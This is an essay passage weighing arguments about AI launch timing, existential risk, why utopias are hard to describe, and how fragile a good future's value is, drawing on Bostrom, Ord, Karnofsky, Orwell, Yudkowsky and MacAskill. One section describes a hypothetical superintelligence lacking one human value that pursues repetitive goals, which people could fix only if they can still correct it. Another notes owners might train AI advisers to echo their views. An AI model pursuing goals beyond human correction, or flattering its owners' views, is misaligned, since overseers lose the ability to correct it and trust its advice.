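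In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a sound moral view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies on its own. He had done the same for future generations in earlier papers. He added that governments care far more about their existing citizens than about everyone who might ever live. This is true but incomplete, because a voter can care much less about people in the year 2500 than about her own children and still be horrified by the thought that nobody might be alive then.

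Haggstrom expected a defense of this kind and called Bostrom's statement of the paper's limits a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will draw anyway. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom says plainly that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but he opens the abstract by comparing superintelligence to surgery, a comparison that holds at most for people now alive.

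One reader in the online discussion imagined a bargain in which killing 97% of humanity today would give the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simple model treats this bargain the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Nearly everyone would find the bargain monstrous. But it would leave survivors who could have descendants, so a 97% chance of extinction looks worse still to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations.

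Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He had shown only that launching would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, under assumptions that leave out a great deal. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery is morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the model doesn't include them, so anyone who accepts them must also accept that life expectancy alone can't determine whether to launch.

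The reader also pointed out that the more elaborate models can imply that it is best to accept a high risk, such as the 32% in the table above. A small concern for future people would lower that risk a lot. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

### Is humanity ill as well?

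A patient who refuses surgery dies, but humanity survives the deaths of its members as long as they have children. The surgery analogy therefore works for humanity as a whole only if, in a world without superintelligence, something threatens to end humanity or permanently ruin it.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known estimate of this danger, a 1 in 6 total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* describes this as the chance of humanity "being extinguished", but Ord also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia.

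Ord's 1 in 6 estimate is a poor measure of how dangerous ordinary life is, because AI accounts for more than half of that risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an online review of the book's figures, breaks down the total. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30, and from a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology at 1 in 50. He puts engineered pandemics in the same range as the unforeseen dangers, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Without AI, the total is roughly 8% for the century.

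Ord says that each of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low, and the reviewer thinks that even this range is surprisingly confident for such a speculative subject. The reviewer also can't tell whether "unaligned AI" covers systems that faithfully obey a power-hungry owner, which makes it hard to work out how much of the total risk would remain without AI. Ord also assumes that humanity will take serious steps to protect itself, and thinks the total would be about twice as high if it did not.

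Even so, a risk of 8% a century is only about 0.08% a year, while about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year in Bostrom's model. A person alive today is therefore about thirty times more likely to die of ordinary causes than in a global catastrophe. Bostrom is right that the baseline is not safe for individuals or for humanity, but nearly all the urgency comes from ageing, so someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival has much less reason to hurry.

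Bostrom summarises a model by the researcher Damon Binder in which waiting another year is worthwhile as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than background dangers lower humanity's chance of surviving the year. In the earlier case, where the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a background risk of 0.08% a year makes the best wait nearly 70 years if future generations count, compared with about nine if only people alive today do. The difference comes entirely from whose future is counted. More than four fifths of people alive today would be dead after 70 years. The best wait would probably be shorter in practice, because safety research is unlikely to keep up a steady pace for that long, and near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous in the meantime.

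### Could ordinary life last anyway?

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, gives a different argument against assuming that progress will continue as it has. He describes "Business As Usual", in which the economy grows by a few percent a year and people can keep up with the changes. This seems normal to anyone alive today, but it has lasted only a couple of hundred years out of thousands of years of civilisation.

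It can't last for ever, either. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about $3\times10^{70}$ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would take up the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

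In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky addresses the objection from some readers that people could keep making life better through creativity, without using ever more material. He had already granted in the original essay that such an economy was imaginable, but only if life and society changed far more than they have in all of history so far. If he is right, growth could not continue this way while ordinary life stayed as it is. Even *This can go on pt 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2% growth for 8,200 years seems impossible.

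Karnofsky sees three main alternatives. Growth could fade into stagnation, it could speed up enormously until it hits physical limits, or a catastrophe could destroy civilisation. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely, since growth has accelerated over the long run, and one attempt to fit a curve to that history projects infinite growth this century. Nobody expects growth to actually become infinite, and researchers disagree about whether the curve has the right shape.

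The arithmetic about atoms is hard to dispute, but it has little bearing on the next few generations. A century of 2% growth would make the economy about seven times larger, and no law of physics prevents that. Stagnation could also be quite comfortable, and some people would call it ordinary life. Karnofsky has shown that steady progress is temporary, which is a good reason not to treat it as humanity's natural state. But someone deciding whether to build superintelligence in the next decade could still reasonably hope for several more generations of steady progress.

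### Would people choose the present if they didn't already have it?

People may also favor ordinary life simply because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

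Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to decrease it. If that person thinks a decrease would be bad too, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best one. That would be quite a coincidence, so they should explain why it is true. If they can't, they are probably biased towards the status quo.

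Bostrom and Ord's original example was a safe treatment that made people more intelligent, but they also apply the test to length of life. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but added that it wouldn't want to shorten the lives people have now. It never explained why the current lifespan should be close to ideal. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also rejects the "full cup" view, on which about seventy years are enough for anyone. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people go on valuing life in old age, but little evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

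The test is harder to apply to AI. Someone who opposes more capable AI could pass it by saying that less capable AI would be better, and the forum author, who was content with a 2010s without AGI, might well say so. Someone who wants to keep today's chatbots but go no further has to justify stopping there. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of justification, including the burdens of the transition and a risk of losses that outweigh the possible gains. Opponents of superintelligence can offer both. In their 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord assumed that the intelligence treatment was safe, but nobody can assume that about superintelligence.

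Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the double reversal test, which accounts for such costs and risks. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, so most people apparently think greater intelligence would be good after all.

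One could tell a similar story about AI. If a virus made scientists slightly worse at research, governments might use better AI tools to keep science moving at its usual pace. If the virus then died out, few people would want to make the tools worse to stop science from speeding up. This is a reasonable argument for somewhat better AI and somewhat faster science. Superintelligence is a much larger change, though, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes. Today's world is unlikely to be better than every slightly different world, but it would be much less surprising if it were better than one particular world that differs in almost every way.

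They also suggest that people find it easier to vividly imagine what could go wrong than what could go right. A tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating an offer to become as intelligent as we are could not have foreseen poetry, music or nuclear weapons. It might have turned down the offer because it couldn't foresee the poetry and music.

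## Why do descriptions of good worlds put readers off?

Hearing about poetry and music in advance might not have won the tribe over. Readers today often dislike detailed descriptions of much better worlds, even when they would welcome most of the improvements one at a time. Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that the problem is with describing such worlds, not with the worlds themselves. If he is right, the forum author could search for years without finding an attractive account of life after AGI and still learn little about how good that life would be.

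Karnofsky had made a similar search, for utopias that people like. By a utopia he means a future much better than the present, thanks to greater wealth, knowledge and technology. He hoped to find social scientists studying this, but the only relevant field he found, utopian studies, had its roots in literary criticism. Most of the descriptions he collected were very old, and he found them unappealing. When he went to the field's small annual conference, a common reason people gave him for attending was that it was close by. They talked a lot about dystopias, and one person told him that they associated utopia with totalitarianism.

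### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and hardship. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and they often become close by getting through them together. Even jokes are usually at somebody's expense. A reader who imagines a life without conflict or hardship may also feel, without quite knowing why, that the friendships would not be the same.

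Utopias sound homogeneous because it is hard to describe a world of people who all live differently. An author usually picks a few activities and customs and shows everyone following them, though they will appeal to only a small part of the population. Readers then wonder what happened to the people who wanted something else, which may be why so many utopias feel totalitarian.

Imagined good worlds seem alien because people value many things in their present lives that they can't name. No author can include all of these things, so readers feel that something is missing. People are also used to improving life one step at a time, and find it hard to feel comfortable in a world that is many steps away.

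Karnofsky's main example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Members of Skinner's community work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, books, tennis, chess or whatever else they like. Karnofsky grants that each of these details would improve most people's lives, but together they make him picture fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. He likes the community even less when he learns that it raises its children together, treats personal thanks as taboo, and provides counsellors to help members follow its code of conduct. He was reacting to Wikipedia's summary of the novel, though, and a summary would make almost any society sound flat.

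Aldous Huxley deliberately included the same features in *Brave New World*. His future society has peace, great wealth and advanced technology, and many of its citizens call it wonderful. The state also engineers and raises all the children, and monogamy has disappeared. One boy remembers waiting almost four weeks for a girl he wanted, and calls the feeling horrible. Critics admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a dystopia. Karnofsky suspects that this is easy, because any future society described in enough detail will already worry readers, and Huxley only had to exaggerate what worried them.

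In Aldous Huxley's Brave New World, a character called the Savage rejects comfort and demands poetry, danger, freedom and sin. A Controller, one of the society's rulers, replies that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, and to have cancer, typhoid and too little to eat, and the Savage agrees. Huxley makes a good case that comfort isn't enough, but he lets the Savage have poetry and freedom only if he also accepts disease and hunger, even though many people today have both poetry and typhoid vaccines.

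### Orwell's toothache

George Orwell complained about utopias long before Karnofsky, in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, an essay he published in the magazine Tribune under the name John Freeman (1943). He thought that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, poverty, disease or overwork, and Orwell wanted to abolish these too, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in the world Wells described. Jonathan Swift could be devastating about human folly, but Orwell found the wise and virtuous horses in *Gulliver's Travels* dreary. Preachers who described hell in terrifying detail fell back on words like "bliss" when they described heaven.

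Orwell thought Dickens gave a rare convincing description of happiness in the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in *A Christmas Carol*, because the family for once had enough to eat. He concluded that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't even imagine it, except by contrast with something worse. Medieval people, for example, sang about spring because it brought fresh food after months of salt pork in smoky huts. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache, because they tried to make a relief last for ever when it was valuable because it was temporary.

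The toothache comparison fits most hopes for advanced AI, because they are hopes to be rid of something bad, such as the risk of extinction, cancer or poverty. People in pain are right to want it gone, but once it has gone they soon stop noticing its absence, and they still have the rest of their lives to live.

Orwell drew his evidence from books, so it gives stronger support to his claim about describing happiness than to his more tentative one about imagining it. People can be content for years without having anything interesting to write about it. A lack of contrast also doesn't explain everything Karnofsky disliked. For example, a taboo on thanking people would be unpleasant even on the first day.

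Orwell didn't see this as a reason to give up on a better world. He argued that socialists were really aiming at human brotherhood, not happiness, and that people often have to pursue aims they can see only dimly. In 1943, for example, people wanted peace, although in his view they had never experienced it and could not have described it in detail.

### What several hundred people preferred

Karnofsky surveyed several hundred people through Positly, an online service for recruiting participants, to test how widely his distaste was shared. They rated the most appealing utopias from his reading, and some he had written himself, on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. Respondents were much keener on single properties, as he reports in a follow-up essay, *Visualizing Utopia*. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all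 averaged 4.5 or higher.

The most popular full description was about freedom. People could do whatever they wanted unless they interfered with someone else's life. They could buy or sell anything and choose how to educate their children, and everyone could afford whatever they wanted. This surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had centered on government did very badly.

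The winning description ended with a promise that everyone would feel "happy, wealthy, and fulfilled" and have strong friendships, so it partly assumed that the society works. This can't fully explain why it won, because a version that left out happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third.

The averages are hard to interpret. A utopia that half the respondents rated 5 and half rated 2 would average 3.5, the same as one that everybody found fairly pleasant. On Karnofsky's explanation, this difference matters, because a utopia that half of people love fails only if the other half have to live there too. How people would rate the present also matters. An average of 3.8 would be poor if they gave a fair description of life today 4.5, but very good if they gave it 3.

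A fuller description also gives readers more chances to find something they object to. Suppose a utopia has ten features, 90% of people accept each one, and objections to different features are unrelated. Then only about 35% of people accept all ten ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Most people could reject the utopia even though the typical person objects to only one feature.

The three properties that scored well are all absences of something bad, as Orwell would have predicted. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an online post that groups proposals for life after AGI, makes the related point that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Karnofsky's results are good evidence of which descriptions his respondents liked, but much weaker evidence of which societies they would enjoy after ten years of living in them, and no evidence of which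 societies could exist.

Psychologists have also studied how ordinary people imagine an ideal society. In samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, most people favoured one of four kinds, which the researchers called modern green, primitivist, futurist and religious. The mix differed by country. Psychologists have found that thinking about an ideal society can motivate people to work for social change. So people don't seem to dislike utopias in general, but they may dislike ones that differ from their own. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to write a utopia for everybody, since someone who longs for a primitivist society is unlikely to enjoy a futurist one.

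### From curing cancer to endless pleasure

An author can avoid offending readers by staying vague. If a description promises only freedom and choice, each reader can imagine keeping whatever they love about their present life. Karnofsky's example is the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework, in which people move freely between many communities. But few people find such a world moving, because it is hard to picture. Details make it easier to picture, but each one gives somebody a reason to dislike it. The forum author asked for a description of a typical day in 2050, which is the kind Karnofsky expects readers to like least.

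Karnofsky responds by describing a range of worlds and letting readers choose the point on it that suits them. At the conservative end, the world is the same as today, except that cancer doesn't exist. Hardly anyone would object to that, and readers can then remove whatever else they think is plainly bad, such as hunger, other diseases, violence and racism. At the radical end, everyone feels as good as possible all the time. People there might be in a stupor of simple pleasure, or enlightened, or reliving one lovely moment forever with no memory of having lived it before. Karnofsky includes this end to show how far the range extends, and doesn't expect readers to want it.

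He also describes two worlds in between. In the more conservative one, people are healthy, safe and comfortable whether or not they work, and can pursue far more ambitious art, games and science. One "song" simulates about fifty years of life for its listener, including a long marriage that slowly falls apart, so that the music playing in a bar just after the divorce has its full effect. People still compete, envy each other, make fun of each other's taste and fail at their chosen careers. In the more radical one, nearly everyone has also become much calmer through meditation and similar practices, and suffers far less from failure and jealousy. Karnofsky admits that this world already sounds a little duller and more alien.

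Karnofsky's last world is a waiting room with four doors, one to each of the earlier worlds. Everyone starts in the room and chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. They might remember that they can return at any time by silently reciting a pass code. Or they might forget the room and return to it after ten years, free to resume the life they left or try another door. They live long enough to try every door at least twice, for 60 or 70 years each time, and anyone can design a new world and add a door to it. Karnofsky imagines that the inhabitants could be digital people, minds running on computers. He finds the waiting room somewhat plausible and satisfying, although he wouldn't call any of the four worlds satisfying by itself.

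The waiting room greatly reduces the problem of homogeneity but creates new problems. Anyone who knows that a pass code will end their troubles isn't living an ordinary life, even behind the most conservative door. Forgetting the room makes the troubles feel real again, but then a person who turns out to be miserable can't leave for ten years because of a decision they no longer remember making. People also care about who is with them. If one half of a couple wants today's world without disease and the other wants permanent bliss, free choice gives each of them a world without the other. Somebody also has to run the room and make sure the doors keep opening, which again raises the question of who holds power.

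The range also shows how hard it is to find a future that is both attractive and likely. Today's world without cancer is the easiest to like, but an AI that could cure cancer would probably change a great deal else. Worlds that include more of those changes are harder for readers to like.

### Is the description at fault, or the world?

Karnofsky's best reason for blaming the description is historical. He thinks the vast majority of people living a thousand years ago, and perhaps even fifty years ago, could easily have taken a description of today's world for a horrible dystopia, even though today's world is probably much better than theirs. Someone who lived through the changes of the last 300 years as they happened might feel all right about where they ended up. For example, many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but anyone who wants to be monogamous still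 can be, and Karnofsky thinks the changes have done more good than harm.

This is a fair reason not to trust first impressions, but it relies on the judgement of people who are already used to the modern world. A devout villager from 1025 who saw how few people now pray might say that we had lost the most important thing in life and forgotten why it mattered. Getting used to a change doesn't prove that nothing was lost. Karnofsky's example about sex is more convincing because people who preferred the old way could keep it, so the example doesn't depend on everyone's tastes having changed.

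Some television shows suggest that writers could remove the worst things in life and still have a story to tell. In *Utopia links* (2021), a short post that followed the two essays, Karnofsky suggests imagining his moderately conservative world by watching shows such as *The Great British Baking Show* or *Ted Lasso*. Their plots mostly don't depend on violence or poverty, yet viewers care a lot about who wins and who falls out with whom. Karnofsky admits that treating these shows as utopias is a stretch.

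A more ambitious argument is that the future could be far better than anyone can now describe if people learned to spend much more of their lives in states like their best moments. Most people can remember times of love, beauty or excitement that were far better than an ordinary day, so human life can clearly be at least that good for a while. Nothing suggests that the human brain, which is small and runs on about 20 watts, has reached the limit of what minds can enjoy.

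The argument is a good reason to think that much better experiences are possible, but a weaker reason to think that whole lives could be much better. If Orwell was right, some of the best moments are so good because they differ from the rest of life. Nobody knows how much of their value they would keep if they became routine.

The opposite explanation is that readers feel uneasy because they have noticed a real loss. MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* points out that many supposed utopias since Plato's *Republic* now look quite dystopian. Their writers were confident in visions that later generations thought obviously wrong, and better writing would not have fixed that. Similarly, a reader who dislikes the taboo on thanking people in *Walden Two* has understood the rule and doesn't want to live under it.

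People can also discover losses by working through the details. *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction* (2021) describes a workshop in which five people acted out a sustainable utopia. They began with about twenty reasons to feel good about it, such as helping others and spending "more time with people than with things". They then used an imaginary invention called Hyperpipe to share what they owned, and one couple sent winter clothes to people who had asked for them. Several conflicts came up. One comment was that people loved sharing things through Hyperpipe but hardly ever left their houses any more. Five people in one workshop can't show how often this happens, but the objection was a good one, because Hyperpipe could reduce the time people spent together, which had made the utopia attractive. A reader who dismissed the unease as fear of the unfamiliar would have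 missed this problem.

The economist Robin Hanson has a less flattering explanation, which Karnofsky quotes in *Utopia links*. Hanson thinks that people praise peace, comfort and justice because it makes them look good, but really crave a fight that lets them rise above others. A utopia gives them little excuse to fight, so their support for it is "paper thin". If he is right, the fault needn't lie with the description or the world, and no amount of detail would help, because no world can let everybody beat everybody else. A world could still offer many different contests, so that more people were good at something, as Karnofsky's world of artists, athletes and critics does. The high scores for a world without violent conflict are also hard to explain on Hanson's theory, unless respondents gave the answer that made them look good, and anonymous ratings can't show whether they did.

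Karnofsky is most convincing about dullness, because people can have rivalry, failure and friendship without hunger or war. He is also right that a short description makes any society sound more uniform than it would be. But some imagined societies really are uniform because they work only if everyone follows the same rules, and readers are right to object to those. The feeling that a world is alien is the hardest reaction to interpret. Readers could feel it because that world lacks something valuable they can't name, or just because it is so different from this one.

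In real life, people can often find out which it is by trying a change gradually. Karnofsky imagines a future in which deep calm becomes easy to achieve. Many people choose it, others decide that it makes the world less interesting, and some of those decline it. He trusts this process much more than anyone's design for a utopia, and expects it to produce something far better. But the process takes time, and people have to be able to refuse. If AI packed a century of change into a decade, people might have to accept or reject an alien world before anyone had lived in it long enough to tell them what was missing.

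## Could a world that everyone likes still be far from good?

People who lived in a new world for ten years would discover only the faults they could feel. The world might also have faults that none of them minded. People today who tried to list those faults in advance would soon disagree, because they have different ideas of what makes a society good.

People disagree much less about what makes a future terrible than about what makes one good. A Catholic, a socialist and a hedonist (someone who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences ultimately matter) would all be horrified if everyone died, or if billions of people lived in agony. A few people think suffering matters so much that they would prefer extinction to a future with a lot of it, but even they agree that billions of people living in agony would be terrible. If the Catholic, the socialist and the hedonist each described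 the best society they could imagine, they would describe three different ones.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives one reason for this asymmetry. Health, money and freedom help with almost any plan, so people with very different plans all want them. A monk and a racing driver both need to be alive and fed. Extinction and famine would take these things away, so almost everyone has a reason to oppose them. But a society that already had plenty of health and money would have to decide what to use them for, and then the monk and the driver would want different things. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

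This may also be why Karnofsky's respondents rated the absence of evils such as hunger above whole utopias.

### What if one value went missing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier version of this point in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values in detail, including the standards people use to revise their values. He worried about powerful minds with goals of their own, and he asked readers to imagine one that had every human value except one.

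A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feelings of love and discovery but not whether they matched anything real, so it would feel that it had found the perfect lover without ever meeting anyone. A third might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the last case was possible.

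Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily see endless repetition as pointless, because it is pointless only to beings who get bored, and human boredom is an accident of evolution. An efficient machine built to seek good dinners would try restaurants until more searching was unlikely to find a better dinner, then order the same one forever. It would have no reason to count this as a mistake, because it would lack boredom, the value that would make it one.

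The argument is persuasive if nobody can correct the machine. If people could still see what it was doing and change its goals, a missing value would be an error they could fix. Yudkowsky also claims only that some losses would be fatal, and he leaves the full defence of that claim to his other writing. Not everyone shares his verdicts, either. A committed hedonist might see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, as long as someone really felt it.

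This disagreement is awkward for Yudkowsky's view because it is between humans. He wanted human values to keep shaping the future, but if people disagree about which losses would ruin it, a future shaped by human values could still be one that many of them would consider worthless.

### A utopia and a gamble

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) test this worry on a future that has no rogue AI and that most people would be delighted to reach. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer.

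Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how close such a world would come to the best that humanity could do. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, meaning that only one in 10,000 of the ways things could go would be better. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

They measure value with gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and a best feasible future counts as 1. The value of any other future $F$ is the probability $p$ at which a gamble between those two would be exactly as good as getting $F$ for certain:

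$$v(F)=p \quad\text{if}\quad F \sim \big(p\,B,\ (1-p)\,E\big)$$

Suppose the best feasible future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. Someone who thinks a guaranteed common-sense utopia is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best future and a 20% chance of extinction gives that utopia a value of 0.8, which makes it mostly great. Someone who thinks even a coin flip between the best future and extinction would be better than the utopia gives it a value below 0.5.

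Many people would find that coin flip appalling, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. If they are right, people should hope for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes hoping for such a gamble from choosing it, since someone could think the gamble better and still think it very wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

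### Mistakes that contented people could make

Serious moral mistakes are common, and the people who make them often don't notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with evils such as slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong.

Many people think the present is just as bad, for very different reasons. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year. People who care about animals see tens of billions of them living in misery on farms. Environmentalists see ruined ecosystems, and religious conservatives see a world losing its faith. Anyone who accepts even one of these judgements has to admit that a rich society can go badly wrong without most of its members minding.

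More wealth and better technology might fix some of these faults. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on choices that abundance wouldn't settle, even if everyone got most of what they wanted for themselves.

One such choice is how many people there should be. Suppose a society could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 20 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is twice as good, at 20 trillion against 10 trillion. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above a certain level counts as a gain, and any shortfall below it counts as a loss. If that level is 30, the smaller population scores 7 trillion and the larger one scores minus 10 trillion, which is worse than having nobody at all. Nobody would complain in either case, because the people in the larger population are glad to be alive and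 the extra people who could have lived don't exist in the smaller one.

The treatment of digital minds, computer programs with experiences or interests that count morally, could matter even more. Philosophers disagree about whether such programs are possible, but if they are, they could vastly outnumber biological people. Society might treat them like today's software, as property that owners can copy, change and delete. They might then suffer, or just have much worse lives than they could have had. Even if they enjoyed their work, it might be wrong to own them. And if death is bad in itself, switching off huge numbers of them would do enormous harm.

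Treating digital minds generously also carries risks. If they could all vote and multiplied faster than people, they would soon control society. Someone who thinks human values have special importance might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. The description of common-sense utopia rules out most suffering among artificial beings, but it leaves open whether people may own them or switch them off, and whether they can vote.

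Asking the digital minds might not settle the question, because developers could design them never to complain. Forethought points out that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came from people who protested and went on strike on their own behalf. Chickens can't protest or strike, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Owners would also have a motive to believe that digital minds were mere tools, and they might train AI advisers to agree with them.

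Society would also be choosing between theories of wellbeing, even if nobody intended to. Hedonists think a life goes well if it feels good. Others think it goes well if the person gets what they want, or if it contains things such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. The theories rarely conflict today. Someone who recovers from malaria, for example, feels better, gets what she wanted and can see her friends again. But an advanced civilisation could build minds that felt constant bliss and did nothing else. A hedonist might want to fill a galaxy with them, while someone who values knowledge and friendship would think that galaxy contained almost nothing of value. If the hedonist was right, a galaxy full of scholars and friends would be far less good than it could have been.

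Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could begin to settle other star systems within decades, or even years, if AI made industry grow explosively. They also think the first settlers could capture essentially everything humanity will ever be able to reach. If people could keep whatever they reached first, a tiny group might own most of it. If everyone alive received an equal share and could trade very little, much of it would go to people who had no use for it or would do harm with it. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of it as a nature reserve, but anyone who thinks a planet full of good lives is better than bare rock would see that as losing most of what was possible.

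People who disagree about nearly everything else can work together to prevent extinction. They have no equally safe option when choosing what kind of future to aim for, because a choice that looks cautious on one moral view is a catastrophe on another.

### When one bad score outweighs four good ones

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that each mistake a society makes could do a lot of harm, because the things that make a future good may multiply instead of adding up. If each mistake did only a little harm, a society could make several and still do well. They compare a future with one serious flaw to a person who has good relationships and plenty of money but also severe depression. That person is only one problem away from an exceptionally good life, yet may be little better off than average.

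In their simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors:

$$V = X_1 \times X_2 \times \dots \times X_N$$

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a collection that includes the essay, gives results for five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but because the factors are multiplied, the average future has a value of only about 0.03 ($0.5^5$). A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, which is only about 7% of the value at the 99.9th percentile (about 0.48). Only about 1.6% of futures reach half of that 0.48. The essay's definition of a mostly great future uses the 99.99th percentile instead, where the value is about 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

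A society that scores 0.8 on all five factors gets 0.33 overall, because the factors are multiplied. One that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth gets 0.1. If the factors were added instead, the second society would rank slightly higher, since its average score is 0.82 compared with 0.8.

Some factors plausibly multiply. If nobody is conscious, it hardly matters how many discoveries the machines make. But other factors seem to add together or compensate for one another. A society with excellent science and poor art would be missing something, but few people would say the bad art destroyed most of the value of the science. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the multiplying model a toy model, and they don't show that population, digital minds, wellbeing and space would each work like consciousness rather than like art.

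The factors may not be independent, either. People wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think carefully about population. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average value rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13% of futures get at least half the value of the best ones. The model also assumes that near-total failure on any factor is as likely as near-total success. If every factor scored at least 0.5, the average value would be 0.24. One failure can still greatly reduce a future's value under all these assumptions, but the tiny numbers depend on the specific assumptions Moorhouse and MacAskill chose.

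### Which moral views are hard to satisfy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a more systematic argument that doesn't rely on this model. They consider futures in which people make no special effort to bring about the best outcome. They call a moral view "fussy" if very few of these futures (fewer than 1%, for example) would be mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many would be.

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources, so two galaxies of happy people are twice as good as one. Humanity might be able to affect 20 billion galaxies, in which case an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

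Filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some ways of using them would probably be far better than almost all the others. In a preliminary survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds very different from ours. But if value is this uneven, a civilisation would have to put most of its galaxies to almost exactly the right use.

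Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system, a conclusion many people find absurd.

People can try to avoid this consequence by holding a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit and each extra galaxy adds less than the one before. Whether this works depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Within that part, each extra galaxy adds almost as much value as the one before, so in practice the view is as fussy as a linear one.

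If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and it is low enough, a common-sense utopia could get at least halfway there. Then the important question is how to count bad things. Let $g$ and $b$ be the amounts of good and bad in a future, and let $f$ be a function that rises quickly at first and then levels off at 1. Someone can apply $f$ to the good and the bad separately, or subtract the bad from the good and then apply $f$ to what is left:

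$$V_{\text{separate}} = f(g)-f(b), \qquad V_{\text{joint}} = f(g-b)$$

Suppose, for example, that $f(x)=x/(1+x)$, and that one future has 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad while another has 5 units of good and nothing bad. If good and bad are counted jointly, the mixed future is better, with 0.90 against 0.83. If they are counted separately, it is much worse, with 0.41 against 0.83, because the unit of bad subtracts 0.5 while the extra five units of good add less than 0.08.

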